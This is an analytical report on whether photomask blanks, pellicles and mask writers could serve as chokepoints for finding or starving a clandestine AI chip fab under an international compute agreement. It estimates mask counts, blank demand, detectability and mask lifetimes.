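# Photomask blanks, pellicles and mask writers as chokepoints for clandestine chip fabs

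## What are photomasks, blanks, pellicles and mask writers?

A photomask, or reticle, is a patterned plate, usually a square of very pure glass, that carries the design of one layer of a computer chip. A chip factory, or fab, shines light through the plate (or, in the newest machines, reflects light off it) to print that layer onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon that is later cut into many chips. A modern chip has dozens of layers, and the plates needed to print one design are called its mask set.

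A mask blank is the coated plate that a mask shop starts from, before it has any pattern. A mask writer is the machine that draws the pattern on the blank. A pellicle is a thin transparent film that the shop fixes above the finished pattern so that dust stays out of focus. The best blanks, pellicles and writers come from a handful of companies, mostly in Japan and Austria. If states agreed to limit AI and one of them secretly built a chip fab, it would still need masks, so it would have to buy these supplies or learn to make them.

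### From a design file to a finished mask

Chip designers release each layer as a file of polygons. Light blurs details smaller than its wavelength, so software distorts the shapes on the mask to make the printed pattern come out right. In *Pushing k1 further*, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, calls these changes optical proximity correction.

A mask writer works only with simple shapes, so another program breaks the polygons into rectangles and trapezoids, a step called fracturing. Reita (2006), in *Advanced mask manufacturing*, put the resulting file for one layer of a 90-nanometre chip at more than 40 gigabytes, and expected it to grow steeply with each generation. (Names such as "90-nanometre" and "7-nanometre" label generations of chipmaking, with smaller numbers for denser chips.) Reita thought this data stage was probably the most critical,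 because a mistake can go unnoticed until the fab electrically tests its finished wafers.

A blank for a transparent mask is a plate of fused silica, six inches square and a quarter of an inch thick, coated with a film of chromium about 50 to 100 nanometres thick. It arrives ready for writing, with a top layer of resist, a material whose solubility changes where light or electrons strike it. Some blanks also have a film of molybdenum silicide, which lets through a few per cent of the light and delays it by half a wavelength. The delayed light cancels stray light at the edges of each shape, which sharpens the image. *Photomasks for Semiconductors*, by the mask maker Tekscend Photomask, describes masks made from these blanks, called phase-shift masks, as standard wherever the printed line is narrower than the wavelength.

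Mask writers use lasers for the coarse layers and electron beams for the fine ones. In 2006 the dividing line was a feature size of about 300 nanometres on the plate. Most electron-beam writers at that time drew the pattern one shaped shot after another, and mask shops still use these variable-shaped-beam writers. A strong beam heats the resist and charges the insulating glass, and both effects distort the pattern, so operators cannot simply raise the current to write faster. Optical proximity correction slows these writers further by adding small shapes that require more shots. Multi-beam writers move several hundred thousand small beams across the blank together and switch each on and off, so an elaborate pattern takes no longer than a plain one, typically a matter of hours.

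After writing, the shop bakes and develops the plate, which clears the resist from the areas that should let light through. A chlorine plasma etches away the uncovered chromium, and the shop strips off the remaining resist and cleans the plate. Phase-shift masks need a second round. In the sequence described in Photronics' *Product-Proven Binary Masks*, the shop coats the plate with resist again and exposes it with a laser tool.

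Technicians then measure the width of critical features at hundreds of points. They also measure registration, which is how far each part of the pattern lies from its intended place, because every layer has to line up with the ones beneath it. Inspecting for defects is harder. On a critical mask for a 90-nanometre chip, no flaw larger than 90 nanometres may remain in a patterned area 120 millimetres square. Dividing that area into 90-nanometre pixels gives about 1.3 million along each side, so the inspection machine has to examine nearly 2 trillion. The machine compares two copies of the same chip if the plate holds them, and otherwise compares the plate with the design file.

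Few masks are free of defects when first made. The shop removes surplus material with a focused ion beam, a laser or the tip of an atomic-force microscope, fills gaps by depositing new material, and tests each repair on an instrument that imitates the fab's printing machine. Some plates are beyond repair, and the shop has to start every rejected plate again. Reita put the yield at rarely more than 80 per cent for an established process and as low as 10 per cent early in the development of a new one.

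The pellicle goes on last. It is a very thin organic membrane stretched on an aluminium frame a few millimetres above the pattern. Dust that lands on the membrane is too far from the pattern to print as a sharp spot. Light at 193 nanometres can cause residues from cleaning or from the frame's glue to react in the enclosed space and form crystals on the mask. Mask makers call this haze, and a fab has to have the mask cleaned when it appears.

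### Why each layer needs its own mask

In the fab, a machine called a scanner sends light through the mask and shrinks the image onto a wafer coated with resist. ASML says the pattern on the mask is four times larger than the pattern on the chip. The scanner prints one copy, moves the wafer slightly and prints the next, until copies cover the whole wafer. The fab then develops the resist and etches the exposed pattern, fills it with metal or implants atoms through it. The fab coats the wafer again and prints the next layer on top.

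Each of these layers has a different drawing. One defines transistors, another the contacts to them, and others the wires above. A mask's drawing is permanently etched in metal, and a scanner can only reproduce that drawing. *From GDSII to Wafer* (2026), a paper on manufacturing superconducting quantum chips, gives the basic rule as one reticle for each process step. There are small exceptions. For example, a shop can place several layers of a small chip side by side on one mask, but each exposure then prints fewer chips.

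A changed design needs new masks for the same reason. If engineers move a few wires, the mask shop has to remake only the masks for the layers they changed, but a new chip needs an entire set. A long production run of an old chip needs few or no new masks, since one mask can expose many thousands of wafers. Reita stressed that demand for masks depends on new designs and redesigns, not on chip volume. A fab's mask purchases would therefore be a better indicator of how many designs it prints than of how many chips it makes.

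### Transparent masks and mirror masks

Deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193-nanometre light for their finest work. The most advanced ones sharpen the image with a film of water between the last lens and the wafer, a method called DUV immersion lithography. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) scanners use 13.5-nanometre light. A web primer, *DUV vs. EUV*, compares the DUV mask to a photographic slide and the EUV mask to a patterned mirror.

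An EUV mask has to be a mirror because practically every material absorbs EUV light, including glass and air. For the same reason, an EUV scanner works in a vacuum and uses mirrors where a DUV scanner uses lenses. The mask starts as a plate of special glass that hardly expands when heated, since the mask absorbs much of the energy that hits it. The blank maker covers this plate with at least 40 pairs of molybdenum and silicon layers, each a few nanometres thick. Each layer reflects a little light, and together they reflect less than 70 per cent. *EUV Masks*, an older product page by the Japanese mask maker Toppan, lists the remaining coats: ruthenium on top to prevent oxidation, a tantalum compound that absorbs light and forms the pattern, and a conductive film on the back that lets the scanner grip the plate electrostatically.

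Reflective masks have problems that transparent masks do not. The light has to arrive at an angle of several degrees so that the incoming and outgoing beams separate, which makes the absorber cast a shadow that the pattern has to allow for. Defects under the mirror are a worse problem. Reita warned that a buried particle only a couple of nanometres in size can ruin the image at that spot, and ordinary cleaning cannot reach it. Pellicles are also difficult because the light has to cross the film twice. In 2006 Reita considered them impossible for EUV, but manufacturers have since made membranes thin enough to use.

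The choice between DUV and EUV also changes how many masks a design needs. The finest pattern that one exposure can print follows R = k₁ × λ / NA. R is half the distance from one line to the next, λ is the wavelength, NA measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k₁ is a process factor that cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure. Immersion DUV scanners reach an NA of 1.35, which gives a limit of 0.25 × 193 / 1.35, or about 36 nanometres. An ordinary EUV scanner, with an NA of 0.33, has a limit of about 10 nanometres.

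Fabs get past the DUV limit by multi-patterning, which means splitting one dense layer over several exposures and masks. For example, a layer of parallel lines 25 nanometres wide with 25-nanometre gaps is too fine for one immersion exposure. The mask shop can put the odd-numbered lines on one mask and the even-numbered lines on another. The fab prints and etches the odd lines, coats the wafer again, and prints the even ones in the gaps. Another technique multiplies lines without a separate mask for each group. The fab coats the sides of the printed lines, then removes the lines and keeps the thin walls of coating. It then needs further masks to cut those walls to length.

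TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has made them both with and without EUV. Its original 7-nanometre process used only DUV and relied on multi-patterning, according to the technology news site DV Hardware, and WikiChip notes that some layers at that generation needed quadruple patterning. TSMC credited EUV with reducing the number of mask layers in the follow-up process, N6. A fab without EUV can therefore still make quite advanced chips, but it needs more masks for each design, and so more blanks.

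### Why an AI agreement would reach into chip factories

The computing power used to train the largest AI models has grown by a factor of about 1.5 billion in fourteen years, according to a figure that Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) cite in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. They propose pausing training above a set amount of computation, because they consider computation easier to measure than danger. Such a threshold is of little use unless someone knows where the chips are. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have inspectors continuously verify how declared groups of AI chips are used, and would require chips to be switched off wherever verification was inadequate.

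Inspections of declared chips do not cover new ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that if every new chip enters the monitored system, inspectors need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. If a state can keep making chips secretly, inspectors must keep searching. This is why proposals for such agreements include controls on fabs and on the equipment and materials that fabs buy.

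No such agreement is in force, so for now a hidden fab would not breach one. The United States and China announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026 (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts quoted by VOA thought it might produce a way for the two governments to notify each other of accidents, but did not expect them to discuss comprehensive governance (*US, China plan AI incident channel*). In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still urging member states to set up a multilateral framework by the following year (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*). President Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*).

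A clandestine fab is a chip factory that a state runs without declaring it to the other parties to an agreement. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) distinguishes this from secretly making chips at a declared fab, either by under-reporting its output or by installing undeclared machines there. Inspectors who visit a declared fab have some chance of noticing either. When the whole factory is secret, they have no site to visit and must rely on outside evidence such as satellite images, informants or purchases.

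Koopmanschap and Barten judge that a covert fab could not make frontier AI chips today, because the factory would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect that to change if dangerous AI comes to need less computation. A hidden fab could also matter without matching the frontier. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how China already makes some AI chips on older machines, in smaller numbers and of lower quality. The Dutch government has blocked sales of EUV scanners to China since 2019, so a hidden fab there would most likely print with DUV immersion and depend on multi-patterning.

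### What makes an input a chokepoint

Making an advanced chip takes hundreds of process steps on dozens of kinds of machine, and a hidden fab would need supplies for all of them. An inspector would learn nothing from most of those supplies. A chokepoint is an input that is necessary, sold by few companies, visible when bought and slow to replace. An input can fail any one of these tests while passing the other three.

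1. Is the input necessary? The fab must be unable to make useful chips without it. A substitute that lowers quality or raises cost still counts as a way round, provided that the fab can go on producing AI chips in numbers that matter to the agreement.

2. Do only a few companies sell it? With few sellers, an agreement can keep track of every sale. The sellers' location counts as much as their number, since a supplier inside the cheating state is unlikely to report its own government's orders.

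3. Can outsiders see the purchase? They have to be able to tell an order for the hidden fab from ordinary trade. A state with a large declared chip industry could pad its normal orders, buy through a front company, or build up a stock before the agreement takes effect.

4. Would it take long to replace? A state that can make its own version within a year loses little when foreign sellers cut it off. The time needed to develop a replacement has to be set against the time that a stockpile would last.

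An agreement can use a chokepoint either to cut off a hidden fab's supplies or to find the fab, and some tests matter more for one purpose than the other. Cutting off supplies can work even if the purchases were never visible, as long as the fab cannot do without the input and no replacement is near. Finding the fab depends mainly on visible purchases. If the state bought everything years earlier, the sales records may show nothing unusual when inspectors start looking.

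## How many blanks would a hidden AI chip fab use?

Demand for blanks follows new designs, as Reita stressed about masks. "Our demand is driven by tape outs, not wafers," says Geoff Akiki, president of Hoya LSI, part of the Japanese blank maker Hoya, in Semiconductor Engineering's *Why Mask Blanks Are Critical*. A tape-out is when engineers send a finished design to the mask shop.

Wafer volume still has some effect. A large fab would use duplicate masks so that several scanners could print the same layer at once, and its masks would wear out sooner. But a fab that printed ten times as many wafers of the same designs would need far fewer than ten times as many blanks.

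An AI chip fab would probably print few designs, because a state can train large models on many copies of one chip. The Chinese electronics company Huawei is a rough guide to how often new designs appear. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints Huawei's processors without EUV. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) lists four main Huawei phone processors made this way between late 2023 and mid-2026, or fewer than two a year. Huawei also designs server, networking and AI chips, and each design needs its own set of masks.

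The fab would start buying blanks before it made any useful chips. Akiki says blanks have to be ready a couple of years before a new process reaches volume production, because the fab needs masks to develop the process.

### Masks in one design

The best public figures on mask counts come from a bar graph that TSMC showed at an engineering conference in 2019. The graph gave each process's mask count only relative to that of TSMC's 16-nanometre process. WikiChip Fuse's *TSMC Details 5 nm* measured the bars and converted them to counts by assuming about 60 masks at 16 nanometres.

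| TSMC process | Relative to 16 nm | Approximate masks per design |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm, DUV | 1.00 | 60 |
| 10 nm, DUV | 1.31 | 78 |
| 7 nm, DUV | 1.45 | 87 |
| 5 nm, with EUV | 1.35 | 81 |
| 5 nm, without EUV (hypothetical) | 1.91 | 115 |

Every count depends on the assumed baseline of 60 masks. Semiconductor Digest's *eBeam Initiative survey shows rising optimism in EUV lithography* gives it some support, reporting that mask makers surveyed in 2015 said sets for logic chips below 22 nanometres had passed 60 masks for the first time. If the baseline were 55 or 65, the 7-nanometre figure would be 80 or 94. Cadence, which sells chip-design software, read the same graph differently, with about 75 masks at 5 nanometres and more than 100 without EUV. A figure of 85, give or take ten, is therefore reasonable for a 7-nanometre chip made with DUV alone.

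A hidden fab would more likely resemble SMIC than TSMC, but SMIC's total mask count is not public. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* documents the complete mask set for SMIC's newest process, N+3, but is available only to paying clients. Ahmad and Wagner cut open the same chip and found wires 32.5 nanometres apart, centre to centre, in its lowest metal layer. Spacing that tight needs quadruple patterning, which takes more masks.

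An anonymous analysis on the forum SemiWiki, a weaker source, estimates the number of masks for the metal layers. Its author infers from photographs of the older N+2 process that the two lowest metal layers take four exposures each and the next two take three each, for a total of 14 masks. For N+3, the author expects 14 or 15. If that is right, SMIC made its chips denser with hardly any extra masks in these layers, and 85 to 90 masks would be a fair guess for the whole N+3 set too.

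Most of the masks in an EUV process are still DUV masks. TSMC said that its 5-nanometre process has more than 10 EUV layers and that each replaces at least four immersion exposures. WikiChip Fuse counts 81 masks for the process with EUV and 115 without it, a saving of 34. If each EUV mask replaces four immersion masks, each EUV layer saves three masks, so the process has about 11 EUV masks (34 ÷ 3). The other 70 or so are ordinary transparent masks.

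### From masks to blanks

The number of blanks that a fab uses in a year is

blanks = designs × masks per set × copies ÷ yield

"Designs" is the number of new designs the fab sends to the mask shop that year, and a design with a few changed layers counts as a fraction of one. "Copies" is the average number of good plates the shop makes from each drawing, including spares. "Yield" is the share of blanks that become good masks.

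Yield is the hardest of these to guess for a secret mask shop. The eBeam Initiative (2018), an industry group that promotes electron-beam mask writing, surveyed mask makers and reported a yield of nearly 94 per cent for all masks and 72 per cent for EUV masks. *2019 Mask makers' survey conducted by the eBeam Initiative* (Fujimura and Willis, 2019) reported 94 and 74 per cent. By mid-2020 mask makers were reporting 91 per cent for EUV. The 94 per cent comes from experienced companies and is an average over all kinds of mask, most of them coarse and easy to make. Reita's lower figures, down to 10 per cent early in a new process, are a better warning of what a newcomer might face.

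As an illustration, take a hidden fab that introduces 3 designs a year with 85 masks each, makes a spare of every second mask (1.5 copies on average) and has a yield of 70 per cent. It uses 3 × 85 × 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 550 blanks a year. The answer moves a great deal with the assumptions:

| Illustrative case | Designs | Masks per set | Copies | Yield | Blanks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One design, no spares, expert mask shop | 1 | 85 | 1 | 94% | 90 |
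| Base case | 3 | 85 | 1.5 | 70% | 550 |
| Base case with an inexperienced mask shop | 3 | 85 | 1.5 | 30% | 1,275 |
| Many test chips, denser process | 10 | 115 | 2 | 50% | 4,600 |

The last row better describes a fab still developing its process than one in steady production. Even 4,600 blanks is small compared with the number declared mask shops use.

### Would the order stand out?

Eleven companies told the eBeam Initiative that they made 599,536 masks in the year to June 2019. The base-case fab's 550 blanks are about 0.09 per cent of that total.

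China alone may now use more blanks than that whole survey covered. *晶片產業之戰*, an article on the Hong Kong news site HK01, quotes an executive at a Chinese blank supplier who puts the country's demand at about 120,000 blanks a month across all grades. That is 1.44 million a year, of which the hidden fab would use roughly 0.04 per cent.

The two totals are hard to reconcile, because China's figure is more than double the surveyed world output. The survey covered only 11 companies, and HK01 reports that the number of independent mask shops in China has risen from four or five to more than fifteen since 2020, so part of the gap may be real growth. The executive may also have counted plates that the survey left out, or overstated the size of his market. Even if China's true demand were a fifth of the quoted figure, the hidden order of 550 blanks would be only 0.2 per cent of it.

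A hidden fab's orders would be too small for an inspector to notice in sales totals, because they would add only 46 blanks a month. No public source gives monthly blank sales, so suppose that China's purchases vary randomly by 5 per cent, or 6,000 blanks, from month to month. If an inspector compared the average of the twelve months before some date with the average of the twelve months after it, chance alone would give the difference a standard error of 6,000 × √(1/12 + 1/12), or about 2,450 blanks. The average would have to shift by about twice that, 4,900 blanks a month, to look like more than noise. The test could detect the fab only if monthly variation were below 0.05 per cent, which is steadier than any real market.

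Buying all 550 blanks at once would not expose the fab either, since they are less than half a per cent of one month's demand. Ordinary waste would also hide the order. If Chinese mask shops achieve the surveyed 94 per cent yield, they throw away about 7,200 plates a month, more than 150 times what the hidden fab would use in a month.

### Counting only the advanced blanks

An inspector would do better to track only advanced blanks and ignore the cheap ones. Suppliers can tell an advanced phase-shift blank from a plain chromium one. Most masks are for older chips, so fewer advanced blanks are sold, though public figures allow only rough estimates of how many.

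One estimate counts masks by the type of writer that made them. Fujimura and Willis reported that variable-shaped-beam writers, which draw the finer patterns, made 30 per cent of the masks in the 2019 survey, or about 180,000. That count is still too broad, because it includes the fine layers of many chips that are far from the frontier.

According to Semiconductor Engineering's 2018 article *EUV Mask Blank Biz Heats Up*, analysts put a high-quality EUV blank at more than $100,000, roughly ten times the price of an optical blank. That suggests about $10,000 for a good DUV blank, which must be near the top of the price range. If it were the average, China's 1.44 million blanks a year would cost over $14 billion, but Valuates Reports' *EUV Mask Blanks Market Size to Reach USD 1.36 Billion by 2031* (2025), a market-research press release, puts world sales of all blanks for integrated circuits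 at $1.557 billion in 2024. The typical blank must cost a few hundred dollars.

The same release values the EUV part of the market at $591 million, which leaves $966 million for all other blanks. If all of that had been spent on $10,000 blanks, it would have bought about 97,000, so the number of advanced DUV blanks sold in 2024 was probably lower. This ceiling depends on the assumed price, and would double at $5,000 per blank.

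The hidden fab needs advanced blanks for only part of its mask set, because its upper wiring layers are coarse. If half of its masks need them, it buys about 270 a year. That is 0.15 per cent of the 180,000 fine masks, or 0.3 per cent of the 97,000. Narrowing the pool raises the fab's share several times over, but the share is still far too small to detect in either total.

The share would be larger within a single country. If hidden and declared fabs have similar mask counts, copies and yields, the hidden fab's share of the blanks equals its share of the designs. Three hidden designs a year would be about 3 per cent of the total in a country whose declared fabs introduced 100 comparable designs, and 13 per cent in one whose declared fabs introduced 20.

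Two things keep that pool from getting very small in China. HK01 reports that the high-end DUV grades serve everything below 28 nanometres, so blanks for a secret AI chip look the same as blanks for much more ordinary chips. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to another chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. The licensing would add legitimate orders for the same blanks a hidden fab would want.

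Demand for advanced DUV blanks may be shrinking elsewhere. Akiki describes fewer leading-edge designs, with EUV taking over some layers that used to need optical blanks. If the rest of the world moves its finest layers to EUV, a country that cannot follow will account for a growing share of the remaining advanced DUV blank purchases. But its hidden orders would still be mixed in with its declared ones.

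### The smaller pool of EUV blanks

The numbers for EUV are small enough that the same order would matter more. A hidden fab with 3 designs, 11 EUV masks per design and 1.5 copies of each mask would use about 67 EUV blanks a year at the 74 per cent yield reported in 2019, or 54 at the 91 per cent yield of 2020. It would also need around 450 DUV blanks for the other layers.

The last good public count of EUV masks is for 2019. Mask makers expected to deliver 2,185 in 2018, up from 1,041 in 2017, and Semiconductor Engineering's *2019 eBeam Initiative Mask Makers Survey Results* lists 2,789 for 2019. At a yield of 74 per cent, the 2019 masks took about 3,800 blanks. The hidden fab's 67 blanks would have been 1.8 per cent of that total.

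The market has grown since then, and newer unit counts are available only in paid reports. *フォトマスクレポート* (2025), from the industry association SEMI, covers the unit sales of merchant mask shops, which are independent and serve many chipmakers. The paid edition of QYResearch's *EUV光罩基板的全球市場* gives EUV blank volumes in square metres, at about 43 blanks per square metre. Without those figures, the best available estimate is the market's value divided by the price of a blank.

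Published estimates of annual EUV blank sales differ by more than a factor of two. For 2024, QYResearch gives $259 million and Valuates Reports gives $591 million. The two may not be independent, since the web address of the Valuates report contains a code beginning with "QYRE". Global Info Research's *Global EUV Mask Blanks Market 2024 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application* gives $187 million for 2023 and growth of 14.9 per cent a year, which implies about $284 million in 2026. *Global EUV Mask Blanks Supply, Demand and Key Producers, 2026-2032* forecasts $1.529 billion in 2032 after growth of 11.9 per cent a year, which implies roughly $780 million in 2026.

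The Japanese glassmaker AGC (2023), one of the two main producers, announced that it was aiming for EUV blank sales of more than 40 billion yen (about $267 million at 150 yen to the dollar) by 2025. That is more than QYResearch's figure for the whole world in 2024. Valuates Reports gives AGC a share of just over 59 per cent, which would put the world market near $450 million. If AGC's share is smaller, as Akiki's claim that Hoya is the clear leader would imply, the total is larger. AGC may have missed its target, but I lean towards the higher estimate on this evidence.

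At $100,000 a blank, the QYResearch figure implies about 2,600 blanks and the Valuates figure about 5,900. The price is also uncertain, because the blanks with looser defect limits that chipmakers use for development work cost far less than $100,000, and Akiki said in 2018 that they made up a high percentage of demand. If the average blank cost $50,000, the counts would double to 5,200 and 11,800. Akiki later mentioned growth of 35 to 50 per cent a year, which he did not expect to last. Three years of such growth from the 2019 count would give between 6,900 and 9,400 EUV masks in 2022, which fits the upper part of the range better than the lower.

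| 2024 market estimate | Blanks at $100,000 each | Blanks at $50,000 each | Hidden fab's share (67 blanks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| QYResearch, $259 million | 2,600 | 5,200 | 1.3–2.6% |
| Valuates Reports, $591 million | 5,900 | 11,800 | 0.6–1.1% |

The hidden fab would therefore use 0.6 to 2.6 per cent of the world's EUV blanks, compared with 0.04 per cent of China's blanks of all grades. With the same assumed 5 per cent monthly variation, the inspector's before-and-after test could detect only a shift of at least 9 to 40 EUV blanks a month, and the fab would add between 5 and 6. The order is still too small to detect, but it falls short by a factor of 2 to 7 instead of more than 100.

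Inspectors would have a better chance of finding a hidden fab from a list of blank customers than from blank totals. Semiconductor Engineering noted in 2018 that only a few chipmakers were adopting EUV, which left blank makers with a limited customer base. An unfamiliar buyer asking for even ten production-grade EUV blanks would be conspicuous, unlike one asking for DUV blanks.

A state that already had a declared EUV mask shop could supply a hidden fab without creating a new customer for blanks. Suppose the shop starts 1,000 EUV blanks a year and turns 910 of them into good masks, but reports a yield of 85 per cent. It then declares 850 good masks and 150 rejects, leaving 60 good masks unrecorded, which is more than the 50 that the hidden fab in the example needs.

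## Could a fab keep one design and stop buying masks?

The estimate of 550 blanks a year assumes that the hidden fab introduces three designs a year. The fab could instead keep printing one AI chip design and buy masks only to replace worn ones. Masks wear slowly because only light touches the pattern during printing, but the light and occasional cleaning damage them over time.

### What wears a mask out

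Masks are cleaned mainly to remove haze, crystals that are commonly ammonium sulphate formed from traces of ammonia, sulphur dioxide and water in the air. Kishkovich, Kielbaso and Halbmaier (2010) reported that masks kept in very dry air printed more than 50,000 wafers between cleans in processor fabs, and 200,000 to 300,000 in some memory fabs. All three worked for Entegris, which sells dry-storage equipment, and they did not name the fabs. Entegris' *A New Solution For Reticle Haze Prevention* describes a test at the Taiwanese memory maker Inotera, which first hoped to print 20,000 wafers before a mask's first clean and later raised its target to 70,000.

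Those figures come from older generations of chips, and haze does harm sooner on finer patterns. Kishkovich and colleagues point out that a crystal's mass grows with the cube of its width. If a new generation halves the width of the smallest speck that prints, a crystal needs only an eighth as much material to reach it, so haze could spoil a mask about eight times sooner.

Each cleaning shortens the mask's life, and Inotera sometimes had to buy duplicate mask sets to keep up production. Cleaning can change the width of the lines, and Nikon Precision's *Advanced Binary Film for 193 nm Lithography Extension to Sub-32 nm Node* explains that finer chips tolerate less of this change, so a fab can clean each mask fewer times. Each cleaning also requires replacing the pellicle. Solid State Technology's *Haze and sun for mask symposium* quotes Franklin Kalk, of the mask maker DuPont, warning that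 removing the pellicle's glue leaves sulphate on the mask, which helps new haze form.

Light also damages the pattern directly. On phase-shift masks, it slowly oxidises the molybdenum silicide, which swells and narrows the gaps between shapes. Dufaye, Thivolle and colleagues (2017) measured this in *Study of aging behaviour on 193nm Phase Shift Masks*, using a test mask for a 40-nanometre chip. The mask carried two copies of the same pattern, and the team aged one with a laser dose of 10 kilojoules per square centimetre, which they equated to printing more than 32,000 wafers. Contact holes on the mask shrank by about 7 nanometres after half the dose and 11 after all of it. The effect on printed wafers was negligible, but inspection found two marginal defects before ageing and 385 afterwards. A standard clean did not restore the holes.

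The test stopped at 32,000 wafers, before the mask had failed. But a 7-nanometre process has tighter error tolerances than a 40-nanometre one, so a mask for a modern AI chip might not last even that long if its blank were equally vulnerable.

Changing the composition of the film on a blank can make the mask last longer. Yamazaki, Gorai and colleagues (2012), in *Attenuated phase-shift mask with high tolerance for 193-nm radiation damage*, cut the damage by about 40 per cent this way. They found that damage rises in proportion to dose, so the same damage would take about 53,000 wafers (32,000 ÷ 0.6).

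Some masks only block light and do not need the phase-shifting film. *193-nm radiation durability study of MoSi binary mask and resulting lithographic performance* (Servin, Belledent and colleagues, 2011) reported that an opaque form of molybdenum silicide is less sensitive to radiation than chromium. Hoya's tantalum-based film appears to be tougher still. *Advanced Binary Film for 193nm Lithography Extension to Sub-32nm Node* (Nozawa, Shishido and colleagues) shows almost no change in line width up to 100 kilojoules per square centimetre, or about 320,000 wafers at the conversion Dufaye and colleagues used. The data come from Hoya, which sells the blank, and radiation is only one cause of wear. *Study of ArF phase shift masks radiation damage induced scum defect* (Hsu, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer kind of defect on phase-shift masks that ordinary wet cleaning does not remove.

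EUV masks have shorter lives than optical masks. EUV light breaks down stray hydrocarbons and leaves carbon on the mask's mirror, which then reflects less light. Particles are a greater problem where a fab prints without pellicles. Chen, in *Mask Contamination*, a newsletter article on lithography, assumes that a mask is cleaned every 20,000 wafers and lasts 10 cleans, or 200,000 wafers. The limit of 10 comes from work at Samsung, which found that cleaning could alter the absorber's line widths after that many cycles, and at Micron, where some patterns became much harder to print. Engineers at TSMC found that oxygen from cleaning passes through the ruthenium coat and oxidises the silicon below, which leads to peeling. Chen also cites an expectation that optical masks last five times as long, which would be about a million wafers.

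Handling accidents are harder to predict. Someone can drop or scratch a mask, and a static discharge can melt fine chromium lines. One accident would stop a fab that had no other copy of the damaged mask, so a hidden fab would want at least one spare of every mask.

### Two million chips from one mask set

Suppose a hidden fab processes 10,000 wafers a month. Each wafer holds about 60 dies, the separate pieces of silicon that become chips, and 30 per cent of them work. The fab makes

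10,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.30 = 2.16 million working dies a year.

Sixty per wafer is about right for a die of 850 square millimetres, close to the largest that a scanner can print in one exposure. If the state put two dies in each processor, as Huawei does in its Ascend AI chips, it would make about 1.08 million processors a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million Ascend processors of all types in 2026.

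Every wafer goes once under each mask in the set, so a single mask prints 120,000 wafers a year, or 600,000 in five years. The fab would not need duplicate masks for speed, because it would process only about 330 wafers a day. Chen's figures imply that an EUV scanner prints around 1,400 a day, and DUV scanners are faster.

The table shows how many masks and blanks the fab would need over five years for a set of 85 DUV masks, if every mask wears at the same rate and 70 per cent of blanks become good masks.

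| Assumed mask life | Basis | Copies of each mask | Masks in total | Blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 wafers | End of the test by Dufaye and colleagues | 19 | 1,615 | 2,300 |
| 53,000 wafers | Same damage on the blank from Yamazaki and colleagues | 12 | 1,020 | 1,460 |
| 320,000 wafers | Dose on Hoya's tantalum film | 2 | 170 | 240 |
| 1,000,000 wafers | Five times Chen's EUV figure | 1 | 85 | 120 |

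A fab that introduced three designs a year would use about 2,750 blanks in the same five years, so in the worst case keeping one design saves little. But the top row overstates the need, because Yamazaki and colleagues say that this kind of radiation damage did not appear with the older 248-nanometre light, which fabs still use for coarser layers. If half the masks in the set wore out every 32,000 wafers and the others lasted five years, a fab that kept one design would need about 1,230 blanks, or 245 a year.

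The number of cleans a mask can stand provides a separate check on how many copies the fab needs. At 50,000 wafers between cleans, a single mask would need about 12 cleans in five years. If DUV masks could also stand only 10, each would print roughly 500,000 wafers, and two copies would easily last the five years. Two copies is therefore a reasonable central assumption if the fab uses durable blanks and keeps its masks dry. The fab would then need 170 masks made from about 240 blanks, more than 90 per cent fewer than the fab with three designs a year.

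A fab with EUV would save proportionally less by keeping one design. If each mask lasted 200,000 wafers, the fab would need three copies of each of its 11 EUV masks over five years. At a 74 per cent yield, that would take about 45 EUV blanks. The fab with three designs a year would use about 67 a year.

### How long real AI chips keep one die

Huawei has sold AI chips under the name Ascend 910 since 2019, and the series has needed at least one new set of masks, although Tom's Hardware says it has "barely changed in years". Photographs of the silicon, also published by Tom's Hardware, show that the 910B, which SMIC reportedly made, has fewer cores than TSMC's original 910 and a quite different layout.

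The 910B die has had a longer run, with the same basic die going into new processors for at least three calendar years. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, counts 507,000 Ascend processors shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs. The 910C, which joins two 910B chips in one package, entered mass production in early 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025). SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to ship 653,000 910Cs that year. For 2026, Epoch AI estimates another 430,000, and RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* cites a Bloomberg report of a plan for about 600,000.

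That does not mean a fab printed it for three years, because Huawei was partly using up a stock of dies. SemiAnalysis reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, and that they fit both the 910B and the 910C. Notebookcheck reports that specialists who took a 910C apart found TSMC dies inside, and that TSMC said it had stopped making and selling the dies by October 2024.

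Huawei's next compute die will probably have a shorter run as the company's leading design. Both versions of the Ascend 950 use that die, according to Epoch AI. The first version went into production in early 2026, and TrendForce lists its successor, the Ascend 960, for the last quarter of 2027.

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, has moved at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI, its H100 began shipping in 2022 and the successor, the B200, arrived in late 2024. Nvidia also kept the H100's die in use longer by selling it with newer memory as the H200. Customers and competitors drive this two-year cycle, so a hidden fab with one government customer could keep its design for much longer.

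### What an old design would lose

A chip does not slow down when a better one appears, but a state that keeps an old design gets less computing from each wafer than a new design would give, and its rivals may improve.

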